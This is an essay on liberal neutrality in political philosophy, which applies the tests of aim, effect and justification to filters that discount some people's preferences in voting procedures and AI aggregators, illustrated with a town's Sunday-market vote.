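# Neutrality of aim, effect and justification as tests for preference filters

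## Liberal neutrality and preference filters

Liberal neutrality is the view in political philosophy that a state should not take sides between its citizens' conceptions of the good. A conception of the good is a person's view, religious or secular, of what makes a life worth living. A neutral state gives a strict Calvinist and someone who lives for mountaineering the same laws, rights and institutions, and leaves each free to pursue their own conception. Perfectionism is the rival view that the state may promote good ways of life and discourage worthless ones.

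The dispute is about states, but the same question arises for any aggregator, meaning a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision, ranking or way of behaving. A town ballot is an aggregator, and so is an AI system that polls its users and acts on the result. The designer of an aggregator can count every preference equally or add a preference filter, which is a rule that drops some preferences, or gives them less weight, before the aggregation. Suppose most of the preferences a filter drops come from people of one religion. Whether the designer has taken sides depends on what neutrality is, and liberals disagree about that.

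### What a neutral state is neutral between

Liberals want politics to be neutral only among conceptions of the good life. A review in The New York Review of Books faults the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman, who defends liberal neutrality, for missing this limit. A neutral state still punishes assault and decides how much tax each person owes. It must not ban pornography on the ground that pornography makes a life worse, though it might have other reasons for a ban, such as harm to the people who appear in it.

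Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003) explains that supporters see neutrality as a generalization of religious toleration. They think the state should stay out of every controversy about what makes a life worthwhile, for the same reason it should stay out of religious controversy. Tahzib's *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism* (2019) cites the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who traces the idea back through John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* to John Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration*. The policies at stake today are less dramatic than those Locke had in mind. Tahzib mentions public money for the arts and "sin taxes" on gambling and drugs.

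Some liberals who defend neutrality think no way of life is better than any other. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, the most influential recent critics of perfectionism grant, at least for the sake of argument, that some lives are better than others. They object to the state acting on that knowledge, often for reasons of respect. Citizens who think hard and in good faith still reach different views of the good, and a government that favors one of those views seems to give lower standing to the people who hold the others. Some critics also argue that people who disagree this deeply will cooperate stably only on terms that none of them has to regard as a victory for a rival view.

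A liberal also does not need neutral foundations for neutrality. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), gives the example of the United States staying neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep the friendship of Sweden, which has decided to stay neutral. The United States is still neutral between Denmark and Norway, even though its reason is partial. Likewise, a liberal can start from a value that some citizens reject and conclude that the state should keep out of citizens' disputes about how to live. The fact that liberalism rests on particular values therefore does not show that the idea of neutrality is incoherent.

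Perfectionists deny that any general principle forbids the state to promote the good. Joseph Raz, whose *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is the best-known statement of the view, held that some ideas of how to live are "worthless and demeaning" and that governments may, and should, try to eliminate or at least restrain them. He also thought that valuable ways of life often need public support, so a strictly neutral state would let much of a culture die out. Perfectionists can still accept that there are many good lives, as Raz did, and he thought these could be incompatible with each other and equally worthy of respect. Steven Wall has proposed a limited form of neutrality, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If two ideals both have followers in a society and reason cannot rank one above the other, a state that promotes the good should support both even-handedly. Wall still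 disagrees with neutralists about ideals that don't qualify, because he would let the state judge an ideal worthless and work against it, which they would not. Tahzib goes further than most perfectionists and argues that states have a duty to promote good lives, not just permission to do so.

Patten, who defends neutrality, wrote in 2012 that rejecting it was becoming the consensus even among liberal philosophers. But a test of neutrality can be useful to people who do not think neutrality is a duty. A perfectionist can mean the same thing as a liberal by calling a policy non-neutral, while still thinking the policy may be right. Tahzib, for example, sides with the perfectionists and still devotes a long chapter to working out what neutrality is.

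### Filters on what goes in

The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), distinguishes two ways of limiting how people's wishes affect a collective decision. An output filter removes options from the decision, however many people want them. An input filter keeps all the options but excludes certain classes of desire from the count of what people want. Most constitutional rights work as output filters. A right of free worship, for example, rules out banning a church, regardless of how many citizens want the ban or why.

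Goodin points out that an output filter differs from an input filter even when it is applied early. Suppose a town is deciding whether to allow trade on Sundays. Some residents object because they are hostile to the traders, and others because they live on the square and want to sleep. If the council removes "no trade" from the agenda, it excludes both groups' objections, but the hostile residents can still act on their hostility when the town decides what remains open, such as the opening hours or the site. An input filter would still count the objections of those who want to sleep, and would exclude hostility from every decision.

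Goodin's filters drop preferences altogether. We can widen the notion to include discounting by giving each preference a weight in the total, from 0 (dropped) to 1 (counted in full).

The standard motive for filtering preferences is a problem facing utilitarians and anyone else who judges outcomes by how well they satisfy people. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) sets out in full the economist Amartya Sen's example of the problem, in which a society of two people has three possible states, x, y and z. In x, person 2 is rich and person 1 is poor. In y, an egalitarian government has moved some of person 2's wealth to person 1. In z, the government transfers no wealth but lets person 1, a sadist, torture person 2, and person 1 enjoys it. Sen stipulates that each person has the same level of utility in z as in y, and that the total in both is higher than in x. For example, person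 1 might have 4 units of utility in x and person 2 might have 10, while in both y and z person 1 has 7 and person 2 has 8. The total would then be 14 in x and 15 in both y and z.

Sen was criticizing welfarism, the doctrine that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the utilities of the people in it. A welfarist has to rank y and z as equally good, because their utility numbers are the same, and has to call both an improvement on x, which almost nobody can believe. Sen concluded that a judgment of social welfare needs information about something other than utility. Goodin drew a more conservative lesson. He argued that knowing why a person wants something is still knowing something about that person's utility, so a utilitarian can distinguish the sadist's gain from the poor man's without abandoning utilitarianism. The utilitarian can still add up utilities but filter them first,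 which Goodin calls laundering.

Utilitarians have a reply to the comparison itself. R. M. Hare held that such cases are fantastic, because in the actual world a sadist's pleasure never comes near to outweighing his victim's pain, and people's moral intuitions developed in the actual world. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, adds that a ban on torture is a sound rule because following it makes people better off in the long run, which is a welfarist reason. Chang replies to Hare that however faint each bigot's satisfaction and however great each victim's suffering, the total satisfaction outweighs the suffering if there are enough bigots per victim, and very small minorities exist. He also raises a more realistic case, asking whether a legislature should count the pleasure that racists take in segregation as a benefit of a segregation law. Counting it might change the outcome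 of a close decision. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in a custody case, *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), and held that a state could not take a child from a divorced mother on the ground that she had married a man of another race. The Court reasoned that the law could not give effect to prejudice, even if prejudice might lie beyond its reach.

Chang's arithmetic seems to deserve more attention than Hare gave it. The ordinary cases are even stronger, because they don't depend on peculiar assumptions about how intensely anyone hates. They make a reasonable case for some filter, but leave open which one and what would justify it.

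Goodin prefers to justify filters by appeal to people's own preferences. If someone wishes he did not have a certain desire, that gives others a reason to leave it out of the count. Filtering may also be justified if people agree, or would agree, to give up their meddlesome preferences on condition that others do the same. Both approaches still count some of each person's preferences, so nobody is excluded from the decision. Goodin is wary of relying on constitutional rights instead of filters. Rights can stop a degrading policy at the last moment, but he thinks that counting votes for degrading someone is already an insult to that person.

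When Goodin wrote, he could find few if any working mechanisms for filtering preferences. His practical proposal was to extend the rules of debate that stop legislators from abusing one another so that those rules also protect citizens. Filtering is simpler in software, where the designer of an AI aggregator can set the numerical weight a preference receives.

### The Sunday market

A town of 100 people asks an aggregator whether to hold a market on Sundays. Forty-five residents want the market so they can buy or sell there. Forty want a quiet Sunday for themselves. The remaining 15 would not hear the noise and do not mind the traffic. They all belong to one faith, and they oppose the market only because they think nobody should trade on Sundays.

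If every preference counts equally, the market loses by 45 to 55. Now let the preferences of the 15 have weight *w*, while everybody else's keep a weight of 1. The market wins when

45 > 40 + 15*w*,

that is, whenever *w* is below one third. At exactly one third there is a tie. A mild discount changes nothing: at a weight of one half, the opposition still musters 47.5.

A weight of one quarter would be enough for the market to win, with 45 against 43.75. But the result would then depend on how many people belong to the faith. With 24 members and the other numbers unchanged, the same discount would give the opposition 46 and the market would lose. Chang makes this point about preferences far nastier than a dislike of Sunday trade. He excludes such preferences outright because, at any weight above 0, they would still prevail if enough people held them.

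Four designers, then, each build a filter that sets *w* to 0. Under all four the market wins by 45 to 40.

The first designer, who made the worth filter, has looked into the faith and judges it a worthless superstition that no sensible town should consider when making decisions about shopping.

The designer of the decline filter has no opinion about the faith's merits. He wants the faith to shrink because he has noticed that a town with fewer faiths is cheaper to run. He sets its weight to 0, expecting that it will slowly lose members if its members never get their way.

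The designer of the peace filter wants to stop the quarrels that have followed whenever the town has counted this faith group's objections. She has no contempt for the faith and does not wish to see it shrink, but her rule excludes it by name.

The external-preference filter drops all preferences about what other people should have or do, whoever holds them, and keeps those about what one wants for oneself. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the first kind external and argued that counting them means counting some people twice. The filter excludes them so that each person counts once. It does not mention the faith, but in this town only the 15 hold external preferences.

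These filters all give the same result in this vote, but a small change to the case can make their results differ. Suppose that 10 of the 45 who favor the market do not want to go to it. They want it because they think the devout ought to get used to living in a modern town. That is a preference about how other people should live, so the external-preference filter drops it along with the objections of the 15. The market now loses by 35 to 40. Under the other filters, which apply only to the one faith, it still wins by 45 to 40.

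Neutrality means neutrality between conceptions of the good, which are different from the preferences that a filter handles. In the example, the wish to buy cheese on a Sunday is hardly a view of what makes a life worth living, but the objection of the 15 follows directly from such a view. A filter affects a conception of the good through the preferences that follow from it, so a rule that does not mention religion can still burden only the members of one religion.

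### Where to look for neutrality

Patten sorts ideas of neutrality by whether they concern a state's intentions in adopting a policy, the policy itself, or the effects the state can expect it to have. Under neutrality of effect, a policy should leave no conception of the good more or less successful relative to its rivals, which requires a baseline against which to compare the policy's effects. Two ideas concern intentions, because an intention can mean a goal or a reason. Under neutrality of aim, a state must not adopt a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful. Under neutrality of justification, its reasons for the policy must not rest on a judgment of what any conception of the good is worth. Patten's own alternative, neutrality of treatment, concerns whether the policy itself accommodates rival conceptions equally.

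Philosophers developed these tests for states, and here they apply to whoever designs a filter, whether a town council, a company or a single engineer.

Arneson complains that what some writers defend as neutrality is not what others attack. This is partly because the main authors use different names for the same ideas. Besides Raz and Arneson, the main authors are Charles Larmore and John Rawls, who both defended forms of neutrality, and Will Kymlicka, whose 1989 article on the subject gave two of the ideas their most common names.

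| Philosopher | Effect | Aim | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz | neutral political concern | exclusion of ideals | exclusion of ideals |
| Larmore | neutrality of outcome | no separate label | procedural neutrality |
| Kymlicka | consequential neutrality | justificatory neutrality | justificatory neutrality |
| Arneson | neutrality of effect | neutrality of aim | neutrality of justification (earlier, "procedure") |
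| Rawls | neutrality of effect or influence | neutrality of aim | procedural neutrality |

Some of these matches are rough. The entries for Raz follow Kymlicka's reading of him. Rawls's procedural neutrality is a stricter notion than Larmore's. It concerns procedures that one can defend without appealing to any moral values beyond very thin ones such as impartiality. Patten uses "intention" for aim and justification together, while Tahzib uses it for aim alone.

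Arneson uses two labels where Raz and Kymlicka each use one. The distinction matters in the Sunday market case because a single label would hide how the two filters' designers differ. The designer of the decline filter wants the faith to shrink but has no view of its worth, while the designer of the worth filter has a definite view of its worth and may not care whether it shrinks.

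## Neutrality of effect and why most liberals reject it

Neutrality of effect requires that a policy, whatever its aim or justification, leave no conception of the good more or less successful relative to its rivals. A tax reform that empties the monasteries but leaves every other way of life unaffected violates this requirement, even if nobody in the treasury considered its effect on monks.

Patten measures success against a baseline and lets the state offset an unequal policy with other policies. A state that repairs the roofs of Methodist chapels can therefore still be neutral if it does as much for everyone else. Let *S*ᵢ(*P*) be the success of conception *i* under a set of policies *P*, and *S*ᵢ(*B*) its success at the baseline. The policies are neutral in effect if *S*ᵢ(*P*) − *S*ᵢ(*B*) is the same for every *i*, whether it is a gain or a loss.

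Some writers use "neutrality of effect" for other requirements. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, takes it to forbid any state action that makes a conception more likely to flourish or die out than it would otherwise have been. A fire brigade that saves churches, mosques and chess clubs alike would violate Lowry's version, because they all flourish more than they would without it, but it would satisfy Patten's. Garimella (1995), in *Impartiality and neutrality*, requires the state to guarantee equal satisfaction to the holders of every conception. This concerns people's final position, whereas Patten's version concerns how much a policy changes it. Patten's version is easier to satisfy than Lowry's and, unlike Garimella's, does not require the state to correct every inequality at the baseline. An objection that defeats Patten's version therefore matters more than one that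 defeats only the others.

Patten, adapting a distinction from Raz, says the success of a conception of the good can mean its popularity or its realizability. Popularity is the number of people who hold the conception, and realizability is how easily they can live by it. The two often rise or fall together, but not always. A law that gives every worker Sunday off makes it easier to keep the Sabbath but may not bring anyone new to church. A persecuted sect can gain converts while its members find it increasingly hard to practice their faith.

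### Raz's version and Kymlicka's reply

Raz, who rejected neutrality, gave it a very demanding form. In his version, a government must ensure, before any other goal, that all people are equally able to pursue any ideal of the good in their own lives and to promote it in their society. Including promotion adds a good deal to the requirement. A vegetarian who can cook what he likes at home can pursue his ideal, but his ability to promote it also depends on how likely his neighbors are to adopt it.

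Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, quotes the passage in which Raz chose this reading. Raz separated a narrower principle, about each person's chances of living by the ideal he already has (realizability), from a wider one that also covers how likely a person is to adopt one ideal rather than another (popularity). He assumed that neutralists meant the wider principle, on the rather thin grounds that they had said little about which they meant and he saw no special reason to prefer the narrower. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski objected that the wider principle puts an impossible and unnecessary burden on liberals, while the narrower one is workable.

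Raz read neutrality strictly because of what he took neutrality to be, not because a strict version was easier to refute. His model was an outsider to a war or a quarrel who could affect the outcome and who helps or hinders both sides equally. He thought that to be neutral in the primary sense, the outsider must also act this way because the effect is equal. If the effect is equal by accident, Raz called it "by-product neutrality."

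Raz argued that neutrality in this sense differs from fairness, using an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children quarrel and each asks their father to step in. The older, stronger child will win whether he stays out of it or helps both equally. Either way, the father is neutral but hardly fair to the younger child. In Raz's view, liberals who want the state to treat citizens fairly should not call fair treatment neutrality. Ignoring citizens' ideals when making policy does not make a state neutral either. Raz told an interviewer that a government that ignores how its actions affect people's chances of a good life is unlikely to affect those chances equally.

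Raz also denied that a state could achieve even a narrower kind of neutrality. A country that sells food but no weapons to one side in a war is neutral in this sense, because people want food whether or not they are fighting. Raz thought the conflict between conceptions of the good has no equivalent of food, because it involves the whole of life and anything a state provides or withholds may help one side. Sadurski replied that most ways of life need some things in particular and can do without others. Extra sports grounds do not help a man who cannot become a priest because the state is militantly atheist, but the state can still try to be even-handed about the specific thing he needs. Iwasa answers that a state that lets the man be a priest disfavors citizens who want to live in an atheist community, since it cannot provide both. That is true, but those citizens' ideal requires other people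 to give up theirs. Patten, for one, does not think the state has any reason to be neutral toward conceptions hostile to other people's self-determination.

Rawls was one of the liberals Raz had in mind. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, which mainly answers communitarian critics, replied that Rawls never aimed at equal results. A state built on Rawls's principles gives citizens the same basic liberties and a fair share of resources such as income. Ways of life then compete for adherents, and some will lose. Rawls accepted this, but he ruled out justifying a law by ranking ways of life. His liberalism is therefore neutral in its justification but not in its consequences. Rawls himself gave up neutrality of effect by name in *Political Liberalism* (1993).

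Kymlicka's reply shows that Rawls was not pursuing an impossible goal, but it does not settle whose notion should be called "neutral." Iwasa sides with Raz and calls Rawls's notion mere rhetoric. The dispute over the word matters little, because once the two requirements have separate names, a liberal can defend one and drop the other. Most liberals have dropped neutrality of effect.

### Every law has unequal effects

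Tahzib remarks that philosophers usually dismiss neutrality of effect in one swift argument, and cites William Galston and George Sher among those who have done so. It goes like this:

1. If a state's laws, institutions and policies advantage one conception of the good over another, the state violates neutrality of effect.
2. Any law, institution or policy will affect some conceptions of the good differently from others.
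3. So no state can satisfy neutrality of effect.

The second premise is easy to support. Suppose a state subsidizes opera and does not interfere with other activities. Lowry, following Kymlicka, points out that when all citizens' taxes pay for a subsidy, unsubsidized activities become relatively more expensive. Brass bands therefore lose ground to opera, even though no law mentions them. Abolishing the subsidy hurts people devoted to opera. A state that tries to avoid the problem by doing as little as possible suits libertarians, as Iwasa notes, and disappoints everyone whose way of life needs public support.

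The premise that all policies have unequal effects is a little too strong. A law that changes the paper size of tax returns presumably neither helps nor hinders Calvinists or mountaineers. Patten claims only that virtually all policies have unequal effects, and this is enough, because one policy with unequal effects that the state does not offset violates neutrality of effect.

A more serious gap in the argument is that the state might offset its unequal effects. Patten's definition allows the state to subsidize opera as long as it compensates elsewhere, so the argument also needs the premise that no state can offset all its unequal effects. Rawls supplied such a premise when he held that laws are bound to influence which views of life last and gain adherents, and that "it is futile to try to counteract these effects." He wrote that we must accept "the facts of commonsense political sociology"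 and called neutrality of effect impracticable.

Rawls seems to be right about real governments. To offset the opera subsidy, a government might pay for brass bands and climbing huts. It would then have to raise taxes to fund them, which would burden ways of life that need money more than those that mainly need time. It would have to offset that effect as well, and so on. A set of policies whose effects balance is logically possible, but no legislature could be expected to find it. The argument therefore shows that neutrality of effect is impossible in practice, not that it is contradictory.

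Iwasa uses a numerical example to argue that the task gets harder as a society grows. Suppose there is only one good, people want different amounts of it, and too much is as bad for them as too little. Person A wants −4 and person B wants 6. The state can be neutral by providing 1, which is 5 units from what each of them wants. Then C arrives, who wants 1. Providing 1 now favors C, and no other amount is neutral, because at most two different points on a line can be the same distance from a third. Iwasa adds that the state could come close to neutrality by providing an amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000.

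That last step holds only if we compare the distances as proportions. At 1,000, the three people are 1,004, 994 and 999 units from what they want, which are nearly equal in proportion. But the gap between the best-served and the worst-served person is 10 units, compared with 5 when the state provides 1. The example also lets the state adjust only one quantity. A real state could provide 1, which satisfies C completely, and compensate A and B with something else worth 5 units to each of them, though it would have to know how much of that other thing is worth 5 units.

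### Nobody can measure the effects

Rawls thought it futile to try to counteract the influence of laws on people's views of life, or even to find out, for political purposes, how deep that influence goes. Unlike the argument about unequal effects, this one implies that no government can follow neutrality of effect as a rule if none can estimate how much each policy changes the success of each conception.

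Comparing a policy's effects on different ways of life is difficult partly because success has two measures, popularity and realizability, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. If a church loses a hundred members after a reform but the remaining members find it easier to worship, it is unclear whether the church has become more or less successful. Even for popularity, the simpler measure, "to the same degree" is ambiguous. A policy that brings 10 converts each to a church of 1,000 and a sect of 20 has an equal effect in numbers, but the church grows by 1 percent and the sect by 50 percent. Realizability is more difficult to compare, because someone would have to judge how much harder it has become to live a life of contemplation against how much harder it has become to live for motor racing.

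Causes are also hard to separate. People join and leave churches for many reasons over decades, so a government that wants to know how its school curriculum affected membership has to estimate how many members each church would have had under a different curriculum.

Iwasa concludes that neutrality presupposes a way to measure conceptions of the good, and that without one the state cannot know what is neutral. But a policy could in principle affect every conception equally without anybody being able to show it, so the difficulty of measurement does not prove equal effects impossible. It does make the test useless for fine comparisons. Coarse comparisons, such as recognizing that closing all the monasteries makes it harder to be a monk, are still possible without an index of realizability.

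### No baseline will do

Even perfect measurements would not be enough to apply the test, because an effect is a change relative to a baseline. Whoever applies it has to specify the baseline, and Tahzib finds a problem with each candidate.

The baseline could be equal numbers of adherents, in which case the state apparently ought to even out the groups. Tahzib describes the United Kingdom as 60 percent Christian, 25 percent atheist, 5 percent Muslim and 2 percent Hindu, with some smaller groups. To even out just those four, the state would have to reduce the number of Christians by more than half and increase the number of Hindus more than tenfold, which hardly anyone thinks a government should try to do.

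Another possible test counts a policy as neutral if each conception keeps its present share of the population. But those shares may owe a lot to past policies that were plainly not neutral. Suppose a state has paid the clergy of one church for two centuries and fined the clergy of all others. By this test, ending the payments breaches neutrality, because the favored church will probably shrink. The test would protect the results of the favoritism that neutralists object to.

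Equal opportunity avoids both problems. Its baseline is a situation in which everyone has a fair chance to live by their own conception, however many people each conception then attracts. Tahzib objects that this makes neutrality redundant. If we already know what a fair chance is, and object to a policy because it denies someone that chance, our objection rests entirely on fairness.

Equal numbers and present proportions are both definite baselines that a government could aim at, and the objection is that it would be wrong to do so. The charge of redundancy is weaker, because a test that follows from a deeper value can still be a convenient way to apply that value. Patten, for example, derives his own form of neutrality from the value of people's fair opportunity to determine their own lives. Tahzib also allows that equality of something else, such as resources, might make a better baseline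 than equal numbers of adherents.

Raz made a bolder claim, that different baselines always give conflicting judgments and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one of them. If he was right, there is no fact about whether a policy is neutral in effect, and the requirement is impossible in a much stronger sense than Rawls meant. Raz's example was Uruguay, which had no dealings with either side in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied something useful to both countries, but only one of them was short of it. If not helping counts as hindering, Uruguay took sides against that country by doing nothing. Yet most people would say Uruguay would have given up its neutrality if it had started sending supplies after the fighting began.

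Sadurski responds to this problem by arguing that Uruguay hindered neither country by staying out, because each went to war with rational expectations about who its suppliers were, and neither expected anything from Uruguay. Iwasa replies that rational expectations can differ even in the same circumstances, depending on what people assume.

Sadurski's argument seems stronger than Raz's in the case of war, because people can find out who was trading with whom before the fighting started. The common judgment that Raz reports, that Uruguay should not have started sending supplies, suggests that people already use the period before the war as their baseline. But a state's relation to its own citizens has no such starting point, because the state ran the schools and wrote the marriage laws before those citizens had any conception of the good. Citizens' expectations also come partly from what the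 state did in the past, so members of a church that has long had privileges will reasonably expect to keep them. Raz's problem therefore remains in politics, even if he overstated it by claiming that no baseline is ever better than another.

### Liberals should not want equal effects

Kymlicka and Arneson, whom Patten follows on this point, argue that a liberal state should not try to equalize the success of conceptions of the good, even if it could.

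Part of the liberal case against neutrality of effect is that people should be free to take up a way of life, change it and give it up. Where people have this freedom, dull and unpopular ways of life lose adherents they would have kept if the law had stopped people from leaving. A state that wanted to prevent these losses would have to make leaving harder or pay people to stay, so anyone who wants the freedom has to accept the unequal results. Kymlicka also sees a benefit in these results. In Lowry's account of his view, groups in a free society compete for adherents in a "cultural marketplace," where he hopes worthwhile ways of life will prove their worth and trivial or harmful ones will lose out. Nobody could learn anything from this competition if the state made up every loss.

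Kymlicka does not think this marketplace is fair to everyone. Lowry quotes him as saying that upper-class white men defined the dominant culture of his society, so women and Black and Hispanic people have had trouble getting recognition for their values. A way of life may decline, then, because the majority never understood it. But Kymlicka thinks things would get worse if the state began to judge ways of life. Minorities would have to defend their practices to officials in the majority's terms, and if they failed they would lose public money as well as adherents. This is a reason for the state not to judge which ways of life are best, but a weaker reason for it to ignore a decline caused by prejudice.

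The rest of the case against neutrality of effect concerns expensive tastes. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a fair share of 100 units of money. Anna's way of life costs 50 units to live fully and Ben's costs 200, so Anna can afford all of hers with money left over, while Ben can afford half of his. To make their ways of life equally realizable, the state would have to give Anna 40 units and Ben 160, so that each could afford four fifths. Anna could then no longer live fully as she wished, because Ben's way of life is expensive. Liberals who think people should bear the cost of their own ambitions will call this unjust. The state could also satisfy a requirement that only compares degrees of success by making Anna's life harder and giving Ben nothing.

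The argument is less convincing for religion than for champagne. A believer whose faith requires expensive rites may have grown up with it and may see it as a duty, not a taste. Sometimes a way of life is expensive only because few people share it, as when a small group has to import its food or build a school for a handful of children. The state has some reason to help with the costs in these cases, but that reason comes from a view about which costs people should bear, and it does not extend to Ben.

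Both parts of the case show that equal effects are undesirable, not that they are impossible. Freedom of choice is a reason not to equalize popularity, while expensive tastes are a reason not to equalize realizability. Sadurski's narrower principle concerns only people's chances of living by the ideals they already have, so it avoids much of the objection from free choice but is still open to the objection from expensive tastes, as in Ben's case.

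### What the defenders can keep

Tahzib finds that only a tiny minority defend neutrality of effect. Robert Goodin and Andrew Reeve titled a 1989 essay "Do Neutral Institutions Add Up to a Neutral State?" The question matters for anyone who looks only at how each office justifies its decisions. The school board, the broadcaster and the planning department may all have impartial reasons for what they do, and a minority may still lose out every time. In 1997 Burleigh Wilkins published "A Third Principle of Justice", whose title alludes to Rawls's two principles.

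Simon Clarke's "Consequential Neutrality Revivified" (2014) challenges the majority view, arguing that neutral justifications cannot be all there is to liberal neutrality and that some version of the effect test is more plausible. As Tahzib notes, Clarke is one of several philosophers to point out that a state can adopt a non-neutral policy for neutral reasons. A government might establish a national church to keep the peace. If only reasons matter, that policy is neutral. This is hard to believe, and an obvious explanation is that the policy will strengthen one religion at the expense of the others.

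That gives Clarke a good case against relying on justification alone, but it does not provide the baseline that the effect test needs or answer the objection from expensive tastes. The explanation by effects is also not the only one, because Patten starts from the same sort of case and arrives at neutrality of treatment instead.

Tahzib defends a weaker view, on which effects are one dimension of neutrality among several. He agrees that no state can make all conceptions of the good equally successful, but denies that this makes effects irrelevant. Suppose a state's laws gradually bring all of public life into line with one worldview, although each law had a respectable reason behind it. Someone who leaves effects out of neutrality altogether has no grounds for calling this state less than neutral. Koppelman (2004), in *The Fluidity of Neutrality*, makes a similar point about fairness. The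 literary theorist Stanley Fish had argued that no system of distribution can avoid all unfairness. Koppelman agrees, but says it doesn't follow that we should give up the idea of fairness or ignore people who complain of unfair treatment.

The practical impossibility that Rawls described rules out only a duty to achieve perfect equality of effect, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. People can still judge that one policy is much more lopsided in its effects than another, at least where the difference is large and the two sides agree on a baseline.

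Unequal effects can also matter to someone who rejects the test completely. Lowry does, but applies an argument from the philosopher Michael Pendlebury to nation-building, the effort to give citizens a common national identity. Kymlicka defends this effort on the ground that citizens who feel they belong together are more willing to support egalitarian policies. This reason does not depend on ranking one culture above another, but in practice the common identity will favor the dominant group. Lowry claims that members of minorities can reasonably find the justification weaker because of the burden the policy places on them, and that other reasonable citizens should agree. The state must then add minority rights before its justification is good enough. The unequal effect is a reason against the policy that the state must answer, though it does not by itself make the policy illegitimate.

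### The effect test and the four filters

In the Sunday market case, the market loses if every preference counts equally and wins under any of the four filters. Compared with equal weighting, then, all four filters make the faith of the 15 less successful. Its members can still rest on Sundays and would not hear the market, so the loss may be slight if success means only the number of members and the ease of private observance. The loss is larger on Raz's version, because the 15 are less able to promote their ideal in the town.

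If the filtered vote is the baseline instead, counting everyone equally makes the faith more successful relative to its rivals, because the whole town has to live by its rule about Sunday trade, including residents who think a day off is for doing as one pleases. Having no filter therefore has unequal effects too, as does almost any default in an aggregator. Equal weighting may be the natural baseline, as its defenders will say, but that is a claim about what each resident is owed, and measuring effects cannot establish it.

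The test also fails to distinguish the filters. In this vote they all drop the same 15 preferences, so their designers' different reasons do not change who gets a market. If the worth filter wrongs the people who hold those preferences in a way that the external-preference filter does not, the wrong cannot lie in its effects on this vote.

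## Why almost every default in an aggregator has unequal effects

In the Sunday market case, the town affects its residents unequally whether or not it filters their preferences. A default is what an aggregator does when nobody has specified otherwise, such as counting everyone equally or refusing to answer. One case does not show that nearly every default helps some groups more than others, and an argument for that general claim should also show where it fails. The argument can start by assuming that someone can measure each person's satisfaction and compare it with other people's. Critics of neutrality of effect doubt that anyone can, but effects tend to be unequal even with perfect measurements.

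### Three groups and two options

An aggregator has to choose between options x and y for three groups of equal size. Group A gets 1 unit of satisfaction from x and 0 from y. Group B gets 0 from x and 1 from y. Group C gets 0.6 from either.

Choosing x or y outright gives one of the opposed groups everything and the other nothing. A lottery between x and y cannot satisfy all three groups equally either. If the aggregator chooses x with probability *p*, the expected satisfaction is *p* for A, 1 − *p* for B and 0.6 for C. A fair coin (*p* = 1/2) gives A and B 0.5 each, but C still has 0.6. Raising *p* to 0.6 gives A the same 0.6 as C but lowers B to 0.4.

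The designer has one number to adjust and two equations to satisfy, since A's satisfaction must equal B's and B's must equal C's. More options can help. Suppose a third option, z, gives A and B 0.7 each and C 0.2. A lottery that chooses z one time in six, and otherwise chooses x or y with equal probability, gives every group about 0.53. A chatbot can write any number of answers to a question, so it will not run out of options. But its designer would have to know how much each answer satisfies each group and find a new balance for every question.

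These figures compare how well off the groups end up, whereas Patten's version of neutrality of effect compares changes from a baseline. If y is already in place, A starts at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.6. The lottery between x and y then raises A by *p*, lowers B by *p* and leaves C unchanged, so the changes are equal only if *p* = 0. The neutral policy is therefore to keep y for certain, but if x were in place it would be to keep x, even though the groups' preferences are the same in both cases.

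Which output counts as neutral therefore depends on the baseline. Neuman (2026) similarly argues in *Justice After Identity* that anyone who calls a language model biased is judging it against some standard. A model that regularly invokes rights, inclusion and tolerance may seem unbiased only to people who have made that outlook their standard.

Equal effects are still logically possible. If C got 0.5 from either option, a coin toss would serve all three groups equally, and any default affects groups equally if they all want the same thing. Research on algorithmic fairness has reached a similar conclusion. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, review proofs that no predictor can meet three common definitions of fairness at once, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rates of whatever it predicts. They also describe tests on 18 real datasets, in which researchers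 who allowed small disparities found many models that nearly met the conflicting definitions. In any realistic population, exactly equal effects would be a matter of luck, but we can infer little from that about how unequal the effects have to be.

### Whom each default favors

The groups now differ in size. Of 100 people, 40 belong to A, 30 to B and 30 to C, and y is in place. The table gives the satisfaction a member of each group can expect under each default.

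| Default | Result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (largest total) | x | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Majority choice | x | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Averaging | a blend, 55 percent x | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Lottery (follow one person drawn at random) | x with probability 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Refusing to answer | y stays | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Leaving out people without data (here, half of A) | y | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
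| Copying existing opinion | x in 55 percent of answers | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

The averaging row assumes that the aggregator can blend x and y, that satisfaction changes in proportion to the blend, and that members of C ask for an even mixture. If the lottery draws a member of C, that member tosses a coin.

Equal weighting selects x because its total is 58, against 48 for y. Majority choice also selects x, but the two defaults favor different people. If each member of B got 2 units from y instead of 1, the total for y would rise to 78 and equal weighting would select y, while the majority would still choose x by 40 to 30. Equal weighting of satisfaction favors groups that are large or care a great deal, while majority choice favors large groups regardless of how much they care. Equal weighting also ignores how the total is shared out. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern,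 Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one response worth 2 units to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are the same, so equal weighting ranks the two responses equally.

Averaging favors people whose preferences are near the middle. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated raters who wanted concise answers of 20 to 35 words, detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, or technical answers of 40 to 60 words. The midpoints of these ranges average about 51 words, which suits the technical group but is too long for the concise group and too short for the detailed one.

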